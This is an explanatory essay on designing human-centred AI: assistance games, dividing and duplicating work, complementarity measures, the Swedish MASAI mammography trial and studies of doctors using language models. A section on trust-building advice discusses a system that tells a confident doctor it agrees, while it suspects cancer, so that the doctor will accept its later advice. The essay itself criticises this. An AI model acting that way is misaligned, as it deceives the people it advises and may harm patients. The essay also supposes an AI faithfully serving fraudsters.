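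Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied games that the same person and machine play many times in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Even with only ten possible preferences and ten possible actions each, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. They found fast algorithms that guarantee the pair, in the long run, at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. But the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which few people will do in everyday tasks.

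### An opponent, a mediator and an accomplice

Research on human-AI teams can't show whether shared goals are necessary, because almost all of it covers cases where people and AI are on the same side. Hughes and Habli found no experiment in which people and AI had to negotiate from opposing positions. Cases outside this research are more informative.

A chess program used for practice selects moves to beat the player, so their payoffs in the game are directly opposed. If the program shared the goal of having the player win, it would give away its queen and be useless for practice. It is still human-centred if it helps the player improve and lets them set its strength and stop whenever they like.

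An ordinary chess program does not share the player's higher-level goal of improving, since it plays the same moves whether its opponent is learning, cheating or another computer. That goal belongs to the player who chose the program, and perhaps to its designers, and the program only has to serve it. A coaching program that adapts its play to what the player needs to learn may share the goal, and a machine in an assistance game might well choose to play hard to help the player improve.

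A mediator can't share the goals of everyone it serves. Suppose an AI system helps two people agree on the price of a used car. The seller will accept anything from £5,000, and the buyer will pay up to £6,000. Every pound the price rises helps the seller and hurts the buyer, so the mediator's payoff can't rise and fall with both of theirs. It can aim for a deal, which both want, but their total gain is £1,000 at any price in the range, so maximising the total gives it no reason to prefer £5,500 to £5,900.

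The mediator also has to cope with dishonesty. If it splits the difference between the buyer's and seller's limits, the price is £5,500 when both are honest. A buyer who claims a limit of £5,200 brings it down to £5,100. If buyers only have to state a number, they lose nothing by lying unless the deal falls through. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this incentive to mislead in games where one robot serves several people. In its version, people reveal their preferences by making real choices before the robot acts. Anyone who misleads the robot has to accept a worse option first, which reduces the incentive to lie.

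The chess program and the mediator show that human-centred AI doesn't need to share its users' immediate goals, but sharing them isn't enough to make an AI human-centred either. If a gang used AI to defraud pensioners, the AI could want the same outcome as the gang, take its goals from them, receive exactly their payoff, and adjust its plans whenever one of them ran into trouble. It would be an excellent teammate and fully under the gang's control. Bratman's account allows for joint activity of this kind, and he mentions people who commit torture together as a case that any theory of the obligations between partners has to address.

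One reply is that a machine should ignore malicious preferences such as sadism and envy, as Russell suggests. This would not stop the gang, who may feel no malice towards the pensioners and simply want their money. The machine would have to count the victims' losses as well. If each fraud earns the gang £100 but leaves a pensioner £100 poorer and distressed for a month, a machine that adds up everyone's gains and losses will refuse to help.

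But such a machine no longer fully shares its user's goals, and it might refuse much more than fraud. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* raises the question of whether anyone would buy a truly altruistic machine. If Ana's robot gave everyone's interests equal weight, it might leave her without breakfast because a stranger across town needed its help more. A product that people will use has to favour its owner somewhat, while refusing to harm others for the owner's benefit. How far it should favour its owner depends on what people owe one another, which the robot's designers can't work out by studying Ana's preferences alone.

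## Must their roles be complementary and never duplicated?

People and machines with the same goal still have to divide the work. Xu's principles of human-centred AI call for complementary roles, in which each makes up for what the other does badly. Taken strictly, this leaves no reason for both to do the same task.

### Dividing tasks by strengths

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors made the best-known attempt to divide work this way. They were advising on the future of American air traffic control, and listed what people and the machines of the day each did better. The table shortens their eleven entries, which *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces in full.

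| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning (drawing general conclusions from examples) | Doing many different things at once |
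| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. For example, a computer would work out whether two flight paths cross, and a controller would decide which aircraft should turn.

Fitts and his co-authors wrote that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and machines have since overtaken people on several entries in their list. Computers now store far more than people can. De Winter and Dodou accept that machine learning has also given computers a form of inductive reasoning, though they still defend the list as a simple and largely accurate description of which tasks people automate. But Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

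In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the list but rejected its comparison of people with machines. He argued that once engineers describe a person's job in the terms they use for machines, they can in principle build a machine that does it better, and will then try to "design the man out of the system". Jordan wanted them to treat people and machines as complementary, not comparable, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the opposite. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes how the comparison also led engineers to try to make people perform as reliably as machines.

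De Winter and Dodou reply that Fitts's list included human abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. Machines now have some of those abilities, which weakens this reply. But Jordan's position has the same weakness, because it also compares people with machines, calling people flexible and machines inflexible. Language models can follow instructions that no programmer foresaw.

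In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) based a division of labour on a record of his own working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements into a comparable form. He wanted computers to take over this work. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would test models against data and do the routine steps in between.

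People would also handle very unlikely situations. Each one is rare, but there are many of them. If a power station has 1,000 possible faults, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given day, operators should expect a fault about every ten days.

Licklider's division of labour allowed some overlap. He expected that a person and a computer might both look for precedents before making a decision, and that the computer would do some diagnosis and pattern-matching in a secondary role. He also conceded that machines might one day do most thinking alone, and guessed that the partnership could last from 10 to 500 years.

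### What is left after automation

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject lists of this kind. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that handing a task to a machine changes the work that remains, because people have to adapt their skills and routines to the machine. For example, a taxi driver with a navigation system has to enter destinations, notice when a route is wrong and decide whether to overrule it, while knowing the streets less well each year.

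The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the same problem in industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge points out that designers automate what they can, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators mostly watch the machine, and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge gives several reasons why they will do this badly:

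- Skills fade without practice, yet an emergency needs more skill than normal running does.
- Operators who control a plant by hand know what it is doing. Some arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over suddenly has no time for this.
- Even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.
- The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who is nevertheless supposed to judge whether those decisions are right.

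It is therefore a bad idea to leave Licklider's rare situations to people who do little else. The Fitts report had already warned about skills fading and people having to take over suddenly.

One of Bainbridge's remedies is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift. This deliberately duplicates work the machine could do, so that the operators remain able to take over. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, also warns against leaving people only marginal tasks, and recommends jobs that include planning, doing and checking a whole piece of work.

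De Winter and Dodou object that theories like Dekker and Woods's don't tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function. The objection is fair, since someone has to decide. Designers can still start by comparing the strengths of people and machines, as long as they then check whether a person could do the job that is left.

### Complementarity as a measure

Researchers now also use "complementarity" for a result, which is that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give a formal definition that builds on work by Bansal and colleagues from 2021. Let L be the error made on a set of cases whose right answers are known. The team achieves complementarity on those cases if

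L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI))

Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 20 patients in 100 and a program misdiagnoses 10. The doctor and the program together achieve complementarity if they misdiagnose nine or fewer. If they misdiagnose 12, the program has helped the doctor, but the program alone would have made fewer mistakes.

Ferrario and colleagues think this is a useful measure but should not be the only standard, for four reasons. It rests on little theory of how a person and a machine should combine what they know. It is available only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the program about today's patient. It is relative, so a team passes even if it gets 60 cases in 100 wrong, as long as each party alone would get 70 wrong. And a good average can hide bad results for one group of patients.

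Their last objection is that the measure doesn't account for the size of the gain or what is given up to achieve it. They describe a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree. Working through their disagreements improves accuracy slightly but takes up the examiner's scarce time and delays trials, so the laboratory sensibly doesn't aim for complementarity.

Complementarity is not necessary for reliability either, since no team can beat a machine that is always right. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat it as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, and advise regulators not to require it. Requiring it could even reward worse machines. If a person is right 80% of the time and a machine 75%, a team that is right 85% of the time passes. If the machine is instead right 90% of the time, a team that is right 89% of the time fails, despite being more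 accurate than the first team.

### Different errors, not different tasks

The formal definition doesn't require the person and the machine to do different tasks. Suppose both answer the same yes-or-no questions, and the person is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be wrong only when both were wrong, so their combined accuracy depends on how often they get the same questions wrong.

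| Overlap | Both wrong | Perfect chooser is right |
|---|---|---|
| All the machine's errors fall among the person's | 10% | 90% |
| Errors are independent | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | 98% |
| Errors never coincide | 0% | 100% |

If the person is wrong whenever the machine is wrong, adding the person doesn't help, however good the method for choosing between their answers. A person can improve on a machine that is better overall as long as the person is sometimes right when the machine is wrong.

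Real choosers make mistakes. If their errors are independent, the person and the machine are both right on 72% of questions and disagree on 26%, with the machine right on 18% of all questions and the person on 8%. Always following the machine gives 90% accuracy, while tossing a coin whenever they disagree gives 72% + 13% = 85%. To beat the machine, the chooser has to settle more than 18/26 of the disagreements correctly, or about 69%. Different errors make complementarity possible but don't guarantee it, and many teams in experiments don't achieve it.

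A team can also give an answer that neither party proposed. If a person estimates that a repair will cost £900, a machine estimates £1,200 and the true cost is £1,050, the average of their estimates is exactly right. This works because their errors are in opposite directions.

Errors can add up when tasks are strictly separated. Suppose a machine reads a scan correctly 90% of the time, a doctor chooses the right treatment from the reading 80% of the time, and neither checks the other. If a mistake at either stage spoils the result, the patient gets the right treatment only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time, even though each may be the best available at its own task.

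### Checking the same work twice

Redundancy means having two parties do the same task so that one can catch the other's mistakes. If two independent checkers each miss 20% of faults, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults get past both.

Shared blind spots reduce this gain. Suppose that ten faults in every 100 are behind a panel that neither checker opens. Each checker misses those ten and another ten of the remaining 90. Even if their other misses are independent, both will miss 10 + 90 × (10/90)² faults, or about 11 in 100. In general, if each misses a share *m* of the faults and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

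P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With *m* at 0.2, this is 4% when ρ is 0 and 20% when ρ is 1. Running the same program twice on the same input usually gives a ρ of 1, so the second run catches none of the mistakes. A person and a machine are often a better pair because, as Ferrario and colleagues note, they often make different kinds of errors. Roles can therefore be both redundant and complementary. Both parties do the same task, and the second check is useful because their errors differ.

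A second check also has drawbacks. If each checker independently rejects 5% of sound parts and the factory discards every part that either one rejects, it discards 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of its sound parts. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid worsened performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

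### Breast screening with one reader or two

Breast screening duplicated the radiologist's role before AI arrived. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is roughly one extra cancer for every 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists to do them.

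Lång and colleagues ran a trial in Sweden, called MASAI, to test whether AI could use the radiologists' time better. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, which worked as follows:

- A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
- One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
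- The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the images without them.
- The radiologists had instructions to recall women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1% for more tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) added results from two years of follow-up, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a screening has missed them.

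| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
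| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI would not increase this rate by more than 20%, as the data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

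The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman, and treating those does more harm than good. It is somewhat reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive kind of early, non-invasive cancer did not increase.

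The program examined nearly every mammogram in the AI group, so most images were still checked twice, once by a radiologist and once by the program. The trial therefore doesn't show that a second check was unnecessary. It mostly replaced the second radiologist with the program, and kept the second radiologist where cancer was most likely. In earlier studies of the same program, about nine in ten of the cancers that screening found were in the group that scored 10.

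The two checks were not independent. A radiologist who sees a score of 2 may look less carefully, and if the program has missed a cancer, no second radiologist will read the image. Standard double reading at the Swedish clinic wasn't independent either, because the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict. Germany's programme does require two independent readers, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

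Another Swedish study, by Dembrower and colleagues, came closer to independent reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the AI's results. A high enough AI score sent a case to joint discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. The three checks together did better than conventional reading. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, so a machine can be a good duplicate for a person.

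The MASAI trial can't show how much of its improvement came from the scores, the marks or the instruction to recall the riskiest cases, because the AI group had all three. It also doesn't establish complementarity in the formal sense, since no group had the AI working alone. The trial used one program and radiologists at a single clinic, most of them with over five years' experience. Those radiologists still read every image, so they were not left with only rare, hard cases. A hospital that let the program clear low-risk images alone would save more work, but nobody would catch the cancers the program missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening.

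### When to divide the work and when to duplicate it

Whether a second check is worthwhile depends on what it catches and what it costs. Suppose the first checker in a factory misses one faulty part in every 1,000 parts, and a second checker would catch 80% of those at a cost of £2 per part. Checking 1,000 parts again costs £2,000 and catches 0.8 faults on average, so each extra fault caught costs £2,500. That is worth paying if the part holds an aircraft's wing on, but not if the worst result is a refund on a toaster. The factory can lower the cost by double-checking only the riskiest parts, as the Swedish trial did with mammograms, but this relies on the risk score being right that the other parts are low-risk.

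Separate roles work best when mistakes are easy to see and undo, or when only one party can do the task. A machine can't duplicate a patient's report that a dose of pain relief isn't working, because it can't feel the pain. A scientist doesn't need to redraw by hand every graph that a computer plots. In such cases, duplication takes time that the person could spend on something more useful.

Separate roles remove a safeguard when a mistake is serious and only one party could notice it. Suppose a machine translates a contract from Japanese, and a lawyer who can't read Japanese then improves the English. Their skills are complementary, but if the machine leaves out a "not", the lawyer has no way to tell. A second lawyer who reads Japanese would duplicate the machine's work on the most important clauses and might catch the mistake. That lawyer should translate those clauses before seeing the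 machine's version, and do this often enough to stay good at it.

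## Do people and machines together beat the better of the two?

People using AI usually do better than people working alone. On average, though, they do worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, so most teams in experiments don't achieve complementarity in the formal sense.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

The best-known evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

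The experiments used different units, such as accuracy or ratings of quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

g ≈ (average score of the team − average score of the other party) / standard deviation

The table compares the team with the person or the machine working alone, whichever did better. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means that the team scored 5 points higher than its comparison. Compared with people alone, the team's average *g* was +0.64.

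| Comparisons | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

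Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more than the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

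In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The meta-analysis therefore provides much stronger evidence about people taking advice from AI than about people and AI dividing up work.

### Do newer systems do better?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that most of these experiments predate today's leading language models. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since covered newer systems in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find studies of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), extract the results and keep the analysis up to date.

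| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 (370 comparisons) | +0.53 (1,955 comparisons) |
| Team compared with the better party | −0.23 (370 comparisons) | −0.35 (171 comparisons) |

The two analyses agree closely, although they share almost no studies. The shortfall looks larger in the second analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. Few of the newer experiments tested the AI alone, and those that did may be unusual.

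In the newer studies, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This supports dividing up work, but the researchers warn that the studies that did so may also have differed from the rest in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the AI agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Trials with doctors

Several studies have tested doctors on written cases with and without a language model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the doctors did.

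Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that doctors lacked skill in using the model. They gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its assessment with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and comment on both. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first and others gave their own first. Both groups beat doctors who used ordinary resources such as search engines.

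In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, who could propose up to three diagnoses. The AI group could revise their answers after seeing suggestions from GPT-5.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 skin doctors with a program that cites medical sources for its answers. The doctors answered each question alone, then could change their answer after seeing the program's answer and sources.

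| Study | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The rows use different cases and scoring, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The last figure comes from Chanda and colleagues' counts, which imply that the program was right in 644 of 736 decisions. Everett and colleagues give 90% for the AI alone in their abstract but 87% in their results. They found no significant difference between the AI alone and either group of doctors using it.

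In all four studies the AI alone had the highest score. With the newer designs, doctors scored closer to the AI but did not beat it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and reached a more cautious conclusion. Only two of the studies could be combined to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy, and the result was compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain.

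### Three ways to waste good advice

A team can fall short because the person accepts wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejects right advice (under-reliance). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that includes both. Let p_H be the chance that the person is right alone and p_AI the chance that the AI is right. When they disagree, the person accepts right advice at a rate HR (the hit rate) and wrong advice at a rate FAR (the false alarm rate). If their mistakes are independent, the team's accuracy is

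p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person rightly rejects the AI's advice, and where the person rightly accepts it. Suppose the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%.

| How the person uses advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of it | 0% | 0% | 60% |
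| Accepts all of it | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Judges it, cautiously | 70% | 30% | 78.8% |
| Judges it, more trustingly | 90% | 59% | 81.7% |

The people in the last two rows are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, by the standard measure from signal detection theory. The cautious one does worse than the AI because good advice is much more common than bad here. The AI is right and the person wrong in 32% of cases, and the reverse is true in only 12%. This helps to explain why teams in the meta-analysis did badly when the AI was stronger, since even fairly good judgement about advice may not be enough to beat it.

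People can rely far too much on a machine's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters chose the error rate, so the experiment doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in clinics.

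The kidney specialists had the opposite problem, because they rejected a great deal of good advice. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of them. Of another 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5.

The skin doctors accepted 64.3% of the correct advice that would have fixed a mistake and resisted 64.6% of the wrong advice that would have caused one. These are averages, and the rates differed greatly depending on whether a doctor thought the cited sources supported the program's answer.

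| | Sources seemed to support the answer | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the sources, and those already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, support in the sources was a sensible clue, although relying on it could do harm in the few cases where it was misleading. The program was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the raters found support in its sources, compared with 65.8% otherwise.

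This points to a third cause of failure, which is that people often have no good way to know when the AI is right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

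Explanations from the AI seemed to help only when people also received feedback. With both, the team's average *g* against the better of the two was +0.30, though this could be due to chance. With explanations alone, it was clearly negative, at −0.31. This makes sense, because people who never learn the right answer can't find out which explanations to believe. But none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something other than feedback may explain the difference.

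One way round the problem is to avoid asking people to judge the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* describes a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If all three are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the final answer is right 89.6% of the time (0.64 + 2 × 0.16 × 0.8). If the people are right only 60% of the time, this falls to 74.4%, which is worse than the AI's 80% alone.

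The AI's opinion also has to be independent, which is hard to ensure. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so and that the doctor's answers had influenced its opinion.

### Teams that did win

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. People working with either model scored higher than they or the model did alone. Adjusted for question difficulty, the average gain over people alone was 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama.

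Copying the model's answers can't fully explain this, because people also improved on questions the model couldn't solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which the AI gave fixed advice with an explanation and people couldn't reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may explain the difference, since it lets people supply missing information, ask for another attempt or notice a contradiction. But the two experiments also used different tasks and different kinds of AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation.

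Skill at working with AI was related to, but distinct from, skill at working alone. People gained more from the model if they were better at working out what information it had, but these people were no better at solving problems alone.

People can sometimes improve on the answers of an AI that does better than they do alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with help from two AIs. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Picking the best AI on the team for each question, with hindsight, would have got about three quarters right. People and AIs together got 81.7%. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' answers, so most of the gain over a random AI probably came from choosing well between the two.

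### Advice that costs trust

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) argues that a person's willingness to accept advice, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends on what the AI said before. People lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore it when they need help. Amin and colleagues call an AI's agreement with human judgement "alignment", a word that elsewhere usually means having the right goals or values.

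They assume that a confident person always keeps their own answer. An unsure person follows the AI with a probability equal to its rate of agreement with them in the confident cases. If it disagreed with 30% of their confident answers, they follow it in 70% of unsure cases. The share of cases that the team gets wrong is then

L_team = L(D_a, h) + L(D_c, m) + [L(D_c, h) − L(D_c, m)] × L_h(D_a, m)

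| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D_a and D_c | The cases where the person is confident, and those where the person is unsure |
| L(D_a, h) | The share of all cases where the person is confident and wrong |
| L(D_c, h) | The share of all cases where the person is unsure and would be wrong alone |
| L(D_c, m) | The share of all cases where the person is unsure and the model is wrong |
| L_h(D_a, m) | The share of the *confident* cases where the model disagrees with the person |

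The term in square brackets is the improvement the model offers in unsure cases, and the last term is the fraction of it that distrust throws away. Suppose the person's losses are 0.05 where confident and 0.40 where unsure. A model with a loss of 0.10 in the unsure cases, which disagrees with half of the person's confident answers, gives

0.05 + 0.10 + (0.40 − 0.10) × 0.50 = 0.30

A model with twice the loss, 0.20, which disagrees with only 10% of the confident answers, gives

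0.05 + 0.20 + (0.40 − 0.20) × 0.10 = 0.27

The second model is worse exactly where the person needs help, but the team makes fewer mistakes because the person listens to it.

People may ignore good advice even from a model that is always right. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a person is right in 90% of the cases where they feel confident. The model will contradict them in the other 10%, and under these assumptions they will then ignore its advice in 10% of the cases where they are unsure. The model can avoid this completely only by repeating the mistakes they are confident about.

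### Two models instead of one

Amin and colleagues propose training two models. One learns to predict the person's answers, mainly from cases where people are confident. The other learns the correct answers, mainly from cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need a measure of the person's confidence.

They tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

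| Source of advice | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained to complement | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models with switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports a relative gain of up to 9% over the standard model, from 69.1% to 75.1%, or six percentage points. The two models without the person were right 82.6% of the time, so adding the person lowered accuracy by more than seven points. The models in the third and fourth rows achieved complementarity, but their teams were less accurate.

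The researchers simulated these team decisions, using the mistakes and confidence of people who had labelled 500 of the images. They also stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy, so that human input could still improve the results. Most importantly, they assumed the rule about trust instead of testing it. Earlier studies give the rule some support, but it doesn't account for whether the AI turned out to be right. A person who gets feedback might come to trust an AI *more* because it contradicted them and was correct.

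### Is agreeing with people manipulative?

In Amin and colleagues' model, advice never changes a confident person's mind. Agreeing with that person therefore can't improve the current decision and only makes them more likely to accept advice later. Suppose a doctor is sure that a mole is harmless, but the system has reason to think it is cancer. If the system says "harmless" so that the doctor will trust its later advice, it misleads the doctor and may harm the patient.

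A defender could answer that the team makes fewer mistakes overall, and that the agreeing model usually gives correct advice because confident people are usually right. Human advisers also choose which disagreements to raise. But staying silent about a small disagreement is different from claiming to agree. The doctor would probably object on learning how the system worked, which is a good sign that it relies on concealment.

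Designers have more honest options. The system could withhold its advice when the doctor is confident and the stakes are low, which would avoid most of the friction without a false statement. It could label one output as a prediction of what the doctor will think and the other as its own estimate. In serious cases, it could openly show an estimate that contradicts the doctor's, along with the evidence. The doctor may then trust the system less, but can decide what to base that trust on.

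### As machines improve

A person can still improve the decisions of a more accurate machine. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the team's accuracy depends on the AI's ability and on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. If the person combined both sets of evidence perfectly, the team would be at least as accurate as either party alone, and strictly more accurate unless the AI already had all the person's evidence. But people combine evidence imperfectly. For example, they may count the same blood test twice because both they and the AI relied on it. Depending on ability and overlap, the best choice may then be the team, the person alone or the AI alone.

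The paper classes GPT-4o as a case where the AI does best alone, but Riedl and Weidmann found that people working with GPT-4o did better than it did alone. So even for the same model, whether adding people helps seems to depend on the task and on how they use the model.

When a person and a machine both estimate a number, the person's estimate should get less weight the less accurate it is relative to the machine's. Suppose the person's average squared error is 4, the machine's is 1, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. A simple average of their estimates has a squared error of (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the machine alone. Giving the person's estimate a weight of 20% and the machine's 80% lowers this to 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8, which is better than either alone. If the person's squared error were 100 instead, the best weight for their estimate would be about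 1%, and the gain over the machine alone would also be about 1%, which in practice would not justify the effort of asking them.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov describes a 2005 online chess tournament in which players could team up with one another and with computers. A strong player with an ordinary laptop could beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once and knew how to direct them. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than the strength of the person or the machine.

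Engines have become much stronger since then, and a person who overrules one during a normal game now usually chooses a worse move. In top correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines, nearly all games end in draws. The human partner may still help by choosing which positions the engine examines, but this rarely changes the result.

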